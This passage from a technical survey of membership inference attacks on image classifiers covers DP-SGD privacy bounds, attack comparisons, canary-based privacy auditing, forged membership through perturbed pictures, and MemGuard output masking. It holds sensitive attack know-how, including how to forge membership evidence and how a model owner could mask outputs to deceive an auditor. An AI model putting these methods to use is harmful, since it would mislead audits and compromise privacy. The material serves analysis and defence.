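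Applying the definition to the models for which the attack outputs "non-member" gives a second limit, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ, which matters only when ε is large. The table combines both limits, using δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Approximate limit at 1% FPR for bell-curve noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 2.0% |
| 1.56 | 4.8% | 0.48% | 2.7% |
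| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 8% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 25% |

The last column estimates what DP-SGD actually allows. A single pair (ε, δ) is a crude summary of a training run, and Boglioni and colleagues also define a finer version, f-differential privacy, which limits the TPR at every FPR. Over many steps, the noise in DP-SGD acts much like one draw from a bell curve. The column assumes two bell curves as far apart as the stated ε and δ allow, which is 0.4 standard deviations at an ε of 1.56 and 1.7 at an ε of 8. By this estimate, an ε of 8 gives more protection than the formal ceiling suggests, though a TPR of 25% at 1% FPR would still be a serious leak.

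Evidence from the model can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε, except in the rare events that δ covers. At an ε of 1.56, an attacker who starts 1% sure of membership can end up at most 4.6% sure, and one who starts at 50% can reach at most 83%. The perturbed query in the earlier worked example produced a likelihood ratio of 29. On a model trained at an ε of 1.56, a correctly computed ratio that high would occur for a member in fewer than one training run in 80,000. An attacker who gets such a ratio should suspect that the shadow models do not match the target.

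### What the ceiling assumes

The ceiling applies to two training runs that differ only in whether they include the candidate picture, while an experiment compares member pictures with different, non-member pictures. The ceiling also holds for the experiment's average rates if each picture's membership was decided at random, independently of the others. If the members were all older photographs than the non-members, an attacker could tell them apart without using the model, and a high TPR would not be evidence of a privacy failure.

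Related examples also weaken the protection. If two copies of a picture always enter the training set together, the effective ε doubles. At a nominal ε of 1.56, this raises the ceiling on the true positive rate at 1% FPR from 4.8% to about 23%, and with three copies there is practically no limit. A person who appears in many training photographs therefore gets less protection than the table suggests, unless the owner calculates ε per person instead of per picture.

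The proof also covers only the algorithm it describes. A bug in the clipping code or a network layer that mixes information between the examples in a batch can void the privacy guarantee. Wen and colleagues therefore replaced batch normalisation, which rescales each example using statistics from the whole batch, before training private networks.

DP-SGD's guarantee covers the model's weights, so it holds however many queries an attacker makes. The number of queries does matter if the owner trains normally and adds noise to the answers instead. Rahimian and colleagues describe one such scheme, randomised response, in which the model returns its predicted label three times in four and a random other label otherwise. With ten classes, this gives an ε of ln 27, or 3.3, for one query. It would be quite a strong defence against a one-query attack like OSLO, because a non-member would get the correct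 label at least 2.8% of the time by chance, so OSLO could not reach an FPR of 1%. But every further query adds to the total ε, and an attacker who asks about many slightly shifted copies of a sample can average the noise away.

### AMIA on private networks

Ali and colleagues tested their attacks on ten convolutional networks trained with DP-SGD (ε = 1.56, δ = 10⁻⁵) on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They reused the shadow models, fitted curves and perturbations prepared for the original, non-private target, because preparing new ones on private networks would have taken too much computation. All four attacks did worse than on networks trained with L2 regularisation. At low false positive rates, AMIA and E-AMIA still did much better than offline LiRA and EMIA, and Ali and colleagues conclude that their attacks are more robust to DP-SGD.

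The results appear only as curves of the running TPR average, without numerical values. In theory, the average TPR over all FPRs up to 1% cannot exceed about 2.4% at this ε. But with only about 100 non-members, the measured average tends to overstate the true one, because the threshold that allows one false alarm lies just above the second-highest non-member score, where the true FPR is about 2% on average. At a nominal 1% FPR, random scores would therefore give a running average of about 1.5%. An attack that reached the formal ceiling would give about 7%, and one that reached the tighter bell-curve limit would give a little under 4%.

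On the original non-private target, AMIA's running average was 3.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 6% on MNIST, and E-AMIA's was 4.5% and 4%. On a test set this small, even those results would fall under the formal ceiling, so the experiment is too coarse to check the guarantee. Averaging over ten networks does not help, because the upward bias is the same for each. The experiment can rank the four attacks, within a range of 1.5% to perhaps 4%.

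"More robust to DP-SGD" can only mean that AMIA and E-AMIA did better than two other attacks under the same conditions, not that they circumvented the privacy guarantee. The conditions were unfavourable to all four attacks because no shadow model was trained with DP-SGD. Private networks are usually less confident, so curves fitted to non-private networks are misplaced for both members and non-members. Some attacks may be less affected by that shift than others for reasons that have little to do with perturbations. EMIA was at a further disadvantage because it trained its shadow models to imitate the non-private target.

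Ali and colleagues say AMIA leads on private networks because their attacks transfer better to unknown networks and work better on networks that don't overfit. Both reasons are possible, but the experiment left out CIFAR-10, the dataset on which offline LiRA had done best when they reused the attacks on non-private networks. The lead therefore comes only from the two datasets where AMIA was already ahead. An attacker who knows about the private training would train the shadow models with DP-SGD too, and the comparison with online LiRA is missing for that case too.

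### Canary with matched shadow models

Wen and colleagues' experiment comes closer to this because they draw the target and shadow models from one set of networks trained the same way. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a clipping bound of 5, once without noise and once with enough noise for an ε of 100. The table shows TPR at 1% FPR, and the top row contains their earlier results for ordinary training.

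| Training | Online LiRA | Online Canary | Offline LiRA | Offline Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.1% | 19.3% | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| Clipping only | 9.4% | 9.9% | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| Clipping and noise, ε = 100 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Clipping without noise nearly halved the online attacks' TPR, although the change of normalisation layer may explain part of the drop. Canary's online lead over LiRA shrank from 2.3 points to half a point. With noise, LiRA was close to chance. Canary's online TPR was 1.8%, or about 45 members found per run compared with about 25 expected by chance, so some signal probably remained. The optimised query made no difference in the offline setting.

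The formal guarantee doesn't explain this result, because at an ε of 100, e^ε is about 10⁴³ and the bound permits a perfect attack. The noise was still enough to defeat LiRA because the guarantee covers the worst possible candidate and an attacker who watches every training step, whereas LiRA uses only the finished model's confidence on ordinary pictures. A large ε therefore doesn't show that a model leaks much, but it guarantees no protection against a better attack or for a more unusual picture.

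Training with DP-SGD cut test accuracy from 88% to 44%. Some of that loss may have been avoidable. Boglioni and colleagues, for instance, used a wide ResNet that other researchers had redesigned to stay more accurate under DP-SGD, with training settings tuned for it. Part of the protection may also have come from the poor fit, since a network that misclassifies more than half of the test images has probably not memorised much of its training set either.

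### Label-only attacks and the cost in accuracy

Peng and colleagues tested six defences against OSLO, including DP-SGD, on a CIFAR-10 ResNet18. For DP-SGD, they used a clipping bound of 1.2 and a σ of 0.005, 0.01 or 0.05, and do not state an ε. Even with σ at 0.05, a single step that uses the candidate can shift the noisy sum by 20 standard deviations, so any formal guarantee would be meaningless and the experiment mainly tested clipping. They conclude that DP-SGD, like regularisation, works only with a loss of test accuracy.

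Early work on label-only boundary attacks found much the same. On CIFAR-10 networks trained on 2,500 images, only DP-SGD and strong L2 regularisation consistently reduced leakage. Under most other defences, even the correctness baseline was at least 60% accurate. These two defences also protected the unusual images that are normally easiest to identify as training members. Ali and colleagues cite this finding as consistent with their own, since their L2-regularised networks leaked more than their private ones.

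Both defences worked by making the network underfit, and both greatly reduced test accuracy. The private networks matched the accuracy of an undefended network only when ε was above 100. In a separate test with noise levels σ of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.1, only the highest clearly weakened the boundary attack, and it also greatly reduced accuracy. Strong L1 regularisation had a similar effect in that test, so L2 regularisation may not be the only alternative to DP-SGD, though neither penalty comes with a privacy guarantee.

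Transfer learning gave the best compromise. When the owner first trained a network on CIFAR-100, treated as public, and then used DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on the private pictures, leakage fell with little loss of accuracy. The differential privacy guarantee then covers only the private pictures.

### Whether private training moves the decision boundary

For boundary attacks, it matters whether DP-SGD makes a network more or less robust in general. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) used measures including the distance to the nearest boundary in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, the number of steps an attack needs, and the curvature of the boundary. It found that private training made networks less robust in some settings and more robust in others. With very strong noise, privacy and robustness no longer conflicted.

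*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) attributes some of the apparent robustness of privately trained networks to gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist nearby but the network's gradients are no longer useful for finding them. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) also suggests, on theoretical grounds, that the added noise can make networks more vulnerable. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) disagrees that private training is to blame. It reports that private networks can be at least as robust as ordinary ones, depending on the clipping bound and the learning rate, and that the settings with the best accuracy are not the most robust. This may reconcile much of the earlier work, since researchers who tune for accuracy would tend to get less robust private networks.

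A change that affects all pictures equally is mostly a nuisance for membership inference. The ceiling limits how much training on a picture can change its distance, whatever the typical distance is. But a threshold set on a non-private shadow model may be badly wrong for a private target. The attack misses members if the target is less robust than the shadow model, and raises false alarms if it is more robust, as OSLO did against adversarially trained targets. Gradient masking would also distort the distances and step counts that PGD produces. HopSkipJump should be less affected because it does not use the target's gradients.

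The 2021 work on gradient masking also found that adversarial examples transferred more easily from non-private to private networks than the reverse, and best between private networks. The non-private-to-private result is mildly encouraging for an attacker who has only non-private surrogates, and AMIA's test on private networks used this direction. But these experiments measured only whether a perturbation causes errors, while a membership query also depends on the effect of training on the candidate, which DP-SGD limits.

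### Auditing with optimised training examples

The ceiling can also run in reverse. If an attack achieves a certain TPR and FPR, then, leaving sampling error aside, the training algorithm's true ε must be at least

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

An attack with a TPR of 12% at 1% FPR would imply an ε of at least 2.5. If the owner had claimed 1.56, the training code would probably have a bug. Testing a claim this way is called privacy auditing.

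Auditors can choose examples for the training set, which an attacker usually cannot do. They create artificial examples, called canaries, that may or may not enter the training set, and then try to tell which ones did. Wen and colleagues use the same word for perturbed queries sent after training. An auditor's success proves that the algorithm can leak, but it does not expose anybody's data.

Boglioni and colleagues optimise 1,000 such canaries at once:

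1. Start from ordinary pictures and add a random half of them to the training set.
2. Train a small network, a ResNet-9, without any privacy protection.
3. Subtract the loss on the canaries left out from the loss on those included.
4. Compute the gradient of this difference with respect to the canaries' pixels, through the whole training run, and adjust the pixels to lower it.
5. Repeat 500 times, with a new random half and new starting weights each time.

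The optimisation produces pictures that a network learns easily if it trains on them but cannot classify otherwise. To a person, they look like random shapes and patterns. The optimisation takes 96 to 120 hours on one A100 GPU and is run once per dataset.

To audit a private network, Boglioni and colleagues train it once with half of the canaries. In the better of their two procedures, the auditor gets pairs of canaries, one of which was used in training, and guesses which one from the loss. The estimate is the largest ε that the number of correct guesses rules out. The next table gives estimates for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a claimed ε of 8. A reviewer had suggested the comparison with "large-gradient" canaries, which are pictures optimised to produce the longest possible gradient on a non-private ResNet-9.

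| Audited network | Ordinary pictures | Mislabelled pictures | Large-gradient canaries | Optimised canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, from scratch | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Wide ResNet, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.63 | 1.79 | 1.21 |
| Small vision transformer, from scratch | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Small vision transformer, fine-tuned | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 1.74 |

Canaries optimised on a small non-private network also worked on larger private ones, including a transformer, and did better than ordinary or mislabelled images in every comparison. Large-gradient canaries did better still on the wide ResNets but failed on the fine-tuned transformer. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the optimised canaries outperformed the large-gradient ones in most settings.

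This transfer seems more robust than that of Canary's or AMIA's perturbed queries, plausibly because an inserted canary leaves a larger trace. The target learns the canary's unusual pattern during training, whereas a perturbed query has to bring out whatever small trace one real picture left. The comparison is indirect, though, because none of these experiments tested both methods on the same private networks.

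All the estimates are far below the claimed ε of 8. An ε of 0.73 would limit an auditor to about 68% correct guesses, while an ε of 8 would allow 99.97%. The gap could mean that the guarantee overstates the leakage, or that the audit is weak because it sees only the finished model and uses a single training run. At a claimed ε of 1, the optimised canaries were no longer consistently better than ordinary pictures, and the estimate from them was zero on the wide ResNet trained from scratch.

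Small estimates of ε also need caution. Boglioni and colleagues tried many numbers of guesses for each network and reported the highest resulting ε, which raises the estimates. With the other audit procedure, ordinary pictures on fine-tuned MNIST networks gave estimates between 0.21 and 0.25 for every claimed ε from 8 down to 1. Leakage should fall as training adds more noise to reach a lower ε, so estimates of that size may be mostly measurement error.

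Auditors with access to the training process can get much closer to the claimed value. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) inserts up to 10,000 artificial gradients during DP-SGD, each confined to its own coordinate so that they hardly interfere, and records the noisy sum at every step. This tests the clipping and noise directly. It needs no adversarial perturbation or transfer because the auditor works inside the training run being tested.

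## Perturbations that forge or hide membership

The attacks described so far assume that the tester chooses the query and that the model's owner answers honestly. But a claimant seeking compensation can alter a picture so that it looks like a member of the training set, and an owner who wants to avoid blame can change the model's answers.

### Making a non-member look like a member

In *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add a forger to the membership game. If the candidate is a non-member, the forger may change each pixel value by up to r before the tester sees the picture. The forger has the target model's weights but does not need to know which membership attack the tester will use.

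PGD raises the loss on the correct label, and the forger does the reverse:

x(t+1) = clip[x(t) − α · sign(m(t))],

where m is a running average of the loss gradients. The step size α shrinks towards zero over 100 steps. These refinements add little, since plain PGD with its sign reversed works almost as well. The forger ends up with a picture of a frog that the target is extremely confident is a frog, and most membership attacks treat high confidence as a sign of membership.

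The table gives the AUROC, in percent, of four attacks at separating members from non-members, first with unaltered non-members and then with forged ones. The targets were ResNet-18 networks, and r was 4/255. Attack R compares the target's confidence with that of models not trained on the candidate. CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with images from a larger collection.

| Dataset | Loss | Attack R | LiRA | RMIA |
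|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63 → 5 | 69 → 11 | 72 → 65 | 72 → 65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90 → 39 | 90 → 48 | 96 → 66 | 92 → 68 |
| House numbers | 56 → 4 | 57 → 6 | 61 → 41 | 61 → 43 |
| CINIC-10 | 73 → 7 | 78 → 16 | 85 → 50 | 83 → 61 |

On CIFAR-10, the loss attack scored a real member above a forgery only 5% of the time. Even smaller changes are enough for larger photographs, because they have more input values to change. On a 100-class set of such photographs, an r of 0.5/255 lowered the loss attack's AUROC from 53 to 21.

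LiRA and RMIA held up much better, especially on CIFAR-10. LiRA's score does not always rise with the target's confidence, although Gao and colleagues say it does. Suppose models trained with a picture have a mean φ of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and models trained without it have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. If the forger pushes the target's φ to 12, Attack R classes the picture as a member because 12 is far too high for a non-member. LiRA also takes into account how unlikely 12 is for a member, and its likelihood ratio is about 1,300 to 1 against membership. If the forger stopped at 6, the ratio would be about 6 to 1 in favour of membership. The table may therefore understate how well a forger with shadow models could fool LiRA.

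Gao and colleagues use "transferability" to mean that one forgery fools several membership attacks, not that it works on several target models. A forger without the target's weights would have to use a surrogate model. Perturbations that raise confidence should transfer about as well as those that lower it, which would be enough to fool the loss attack. But a perturbation that raises every model's confidence also affects the tester's shadow models, so it should do little against LiRA or Attack R.

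### The trace a forgery leaves

The forger's search tends to end where the loss is nearly flat, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture is unusually short. Higher confidence alone does not explain this, because among pictures with a confidence between 0.98 and 0.99, the average gradient length was 0.82 for real members and 0.49 for forgeries.

Gao and colleagues support the observation with a short derivation. If g is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, one step of size α changes the gradient's squared length to about

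‖g‖² − 2α · gᵀH sign(g) + α² · ‖H sign(g)‖².

For a small α, this is less than ‖g‖² if gᵀH sign(g) is positive, which roughly means that the loss levels off as it falls. The proof assumes this condition without proving it, so the gradient tends to be short but isn't guaranteed to be.

A detector that flags short gradients had an AUROC of 91 on CIFAR-10 at an r of 4/255. It does worse at smaller r, where the forgeries are fainter. Gao and colleagues also tested a version that needs only confidence scores. It estimates the gradient by nudging the picture back and forth in 100 random directions, which takes 200 queries, and its AUROC was about 82.

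A forger who knows about the detector can try to keep the gradient's norm large. The next table shows the results on CIFAR-10 as the forger gave this goal more weight.

| Weight on avoiding detection | LiRA's AUROC | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No forgery | 72 | – |
| 0 | 65 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 67 | 87 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 59 |

Once the forgery was hard to detect, it no longer misled LiRA. Gao and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but they tested it on an attack that forgery had barely affected in the first place. The loss attack, which dropped 58 points on the same dataset, would be a harder test of that claim. The printed objective penalises long gradients, which would make forgeries easier to detect. The reported results fit the opposite sign, so the printed sign is probably a misprint.

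Gao and colleagues also use the trace in the membership attack, multiplying the attack's score by tanh(λ‖g‖). This factor is close to zero for very short gradients and never exceeds one. They tested it on sets made up of half members, a quarter unaltered non-members and a quarter forgeries. With the best λ, LiRA's AUROC rose from 68 to 79 on CIFAR-10 and from 51 to 73 on house numbers, but its TPR at 1% FPR on CIFAR-10 rose only from 2.8% to 4.6%. With a poor λ, the AUROC on house numbers was only 58. The correction also lowers the scores of real members that have short gradients. Every test set contained forgeries, so it is unclear how much the correction weakens the attack when there are none.

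The paper also claims that forgery becomes more effective against models trained with L1 regularisation, distillation or DP-SGD. LiRA's AUROC on those models was between 55 and 60 when all the non-members were forged, and about the same when only half were. Most of the drop in AUROC therefore seems to come from the defences, which leave LiRA little signal even without forgery.

### False positives from lookalikes and planted data

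Rezaei and Liu (2022) had already used perturbed non-members to cause false positives in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, although Gao and colleagues describe this weakness as previously overlooked. Rezaei and Liu imagine a trial in which an auditor lists pictures that a company allegedly trained on. The company responds with pictures that everyone agrees are non-members, and shows that the auditor's attack flags those as members too.

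To make such a picture, the company perturbs a non-member until the target's last hidden layer gives it almost the same representation as a picture on the auditor's list. The company needs its own model to do this but doesn't need to know the auditor's method. At an r of 0.05, or about 13/255, LiRA's false positive rate rose from 0.03% to about 3% on a CIFAR-10 network and to 11% on a CIFAR-100 network. Perturbations of that size were visible, but those at an r of 0.01 were not and still worked. For some other attacks the rate rose more than a thousandfold, but from starting rates as low as 0.003%, which a single false positive can produce.

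Unaltered pictures that resemble members also caused false positives. When Rezaei and Liu searched a separate set of house numbers for the pictures closest to the members, LiRA's false positive rate rose from 1.3% to 4%. On CIFAR-10 it rose about thirtyfold, but they searched CINIC-10, which contains the CIFAR-10 pictures, so that result holds only if they excluded them. They conclude that the attacks are better at identifying the kind of picture a model has memorised than the exact picture.

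An adversary can also forge membership through the training data. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) considers an adversary who plants data on the web, for instance in Wikipedia. None of this data is close enough to the candidate to count as a copy, but a model trained on it appears to have trained on the candidate. Inspecting the candidate for a perturbation would not reveal the forgery, because the adversary leaves the candidate unchanged.

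### MemGuard

The owner can hide membership by perturbing the model's output instead of the picture. Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, treat the list of confidence scores as an input to the attacker's membership classifier and turn it into an adversarial example. The defence works as follows:

1. The owner trains a classifier that predicts membership from the target's confidence scores.
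2. For each query, the owner looks for the smallest change to the scores that makes this classifier output 0.5. The top class must stay the same, and the scores must still add up to one.
3. The owner applies the change with probability min(B/d, 1), where d is the sum of the absolute changes and B is the average distortion that the owner will accept.

If the change has size 0.5 and B is 0.4, the owner applies it with probability 0.8. A repeated query always gets the same answer, since an attacker could otherwise compare the answers and work out the true scores. MemGuard relies on transfer because the owner does not know the attacker's classifier and has to hope that a change that causes errors in one classifier will also cause them in another.

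On a dataset of places people had visited, MemGuard reduced every attack that Jia and colleagues tested to 50% accuracy, with an average distortion of about 0.8. The best attack had reached 81% without the defence. But the correctness baseline would still score about 70%, because the target had 100% training accuracy and 60.3% test accuracy, and MemGuard never changes the predicted label. On their images of tissue samples, the baseline would score 63.5%, slightly more than any attack they ran on the undefended model.

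Label-only attacks get around MemGuard for the same reason. On hospital records, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that MemGuard cut a confidence attack's accuracy from 84.0% to 50.0%, while an attack that counts how often random noise leaves the label unchanged stayed at 80.3%. Peng and colleagues also found MemGuard ineffective against OSLO, as they had expected.

Even attackers who rely on confidence scores can recover some of what MemGuard hides. Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out that the original tests used attacks tuned on models without MemGuard, so those attacks relied on the high scores that it removes. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) reports that the protection is much weaker against attackers who adapt to it. Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest comparing a confidence attack with the correctness baseline; if the confidence attack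 does clearly worse, the owner is probably masking the scores.

MemGuard keeps the labels intact because customers need them, but an owner trying to deceive an auditor does not have to. The owner knows the training set and could return a wrong label whenever a query closely resembles a training example. Few customers would notice, since they rarely submit training examples. Label-only attacks therefore defeat MemGuard but may fail against a dishonest owner, so an auditor would be safer with a verified copy of the weights.

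### What a positive result is worth

Suppose an attack finds 10% of members at 1% FPR, so that without forgeries a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by 10. If 5% of claimants whose pictures are non-members submit forgeries that always succeed, the effective FPR rises to about 6%, and a positive result multiplies the odds by only 1.7. Even a few forgers can therefore make a positive result much weaker evidence, unless the tester controls where the pictures come from.

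In a privacy audit, the auditor usually chooses the records to test. An owner who audits a model internally draws known members and non-members from the company's own data, so nobody has a reason to forge membership. The risk is greater for an outside auditor, because the owner may mask the model's scores to make the leakage look small. Cryptographic certificates do not fully solve this problem. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) reports that an owner can fill a dataset with copies of certain records and still prove that DP-SGD ran correctly on that fixed dataset. The copied records then get much less privacy than the certificate states.

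Either party could cheat a check that an owner has deleted somebody's data. The person who asked for deletion could submit a doctored picture so that the owner appears to have kept the data, and the owner could mask the model's outputs to hide that it still depends on the data. Even if both are honest, a negative result is only weak evidence of deletion. The same attack misses 90% of members, so a negative result lowers a starting 50% probability of membership only to 48%.

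In a dispute over training data, the most direct safeguard against forgery is to test a copy of the picture that the claimant could not have altered, such as one from an independent archive. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that forgery fails if the tester can get the original. Even with an unaltered copy, the test can still give a false positive. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can establish the false positive rate for a large commercial model. Measuring it would mean retraining the model many times without the disputed example to see how often it still looked as if it had trained on that example, and outsiders do not have the data to do this. Testing the attack on other examples, such as articles published after the model's training data was collected, does not measure this rate, because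 newer articles differ from the training data in topic and style.

Zhang and colleagues propose that data owners prepare their evidence in advance. A news publisher could hide a random nine-digit number in each article before publishing it, then later check how the model ranks that number among all the alternatives. If the model never trained on the number, and the number did not influence anything else in the training data, the chance that it ranks among the top k of N possible numbers is at most k/N. Counting a rank in the top 1% as evidence of training would therefore give a false positive rate of at most 1%, with no retraining or shadow models. A dishonest publisher could still pick a high-ranking number afterwards and claim to have chosen it at random, so a court would need a record of the number from before publication.
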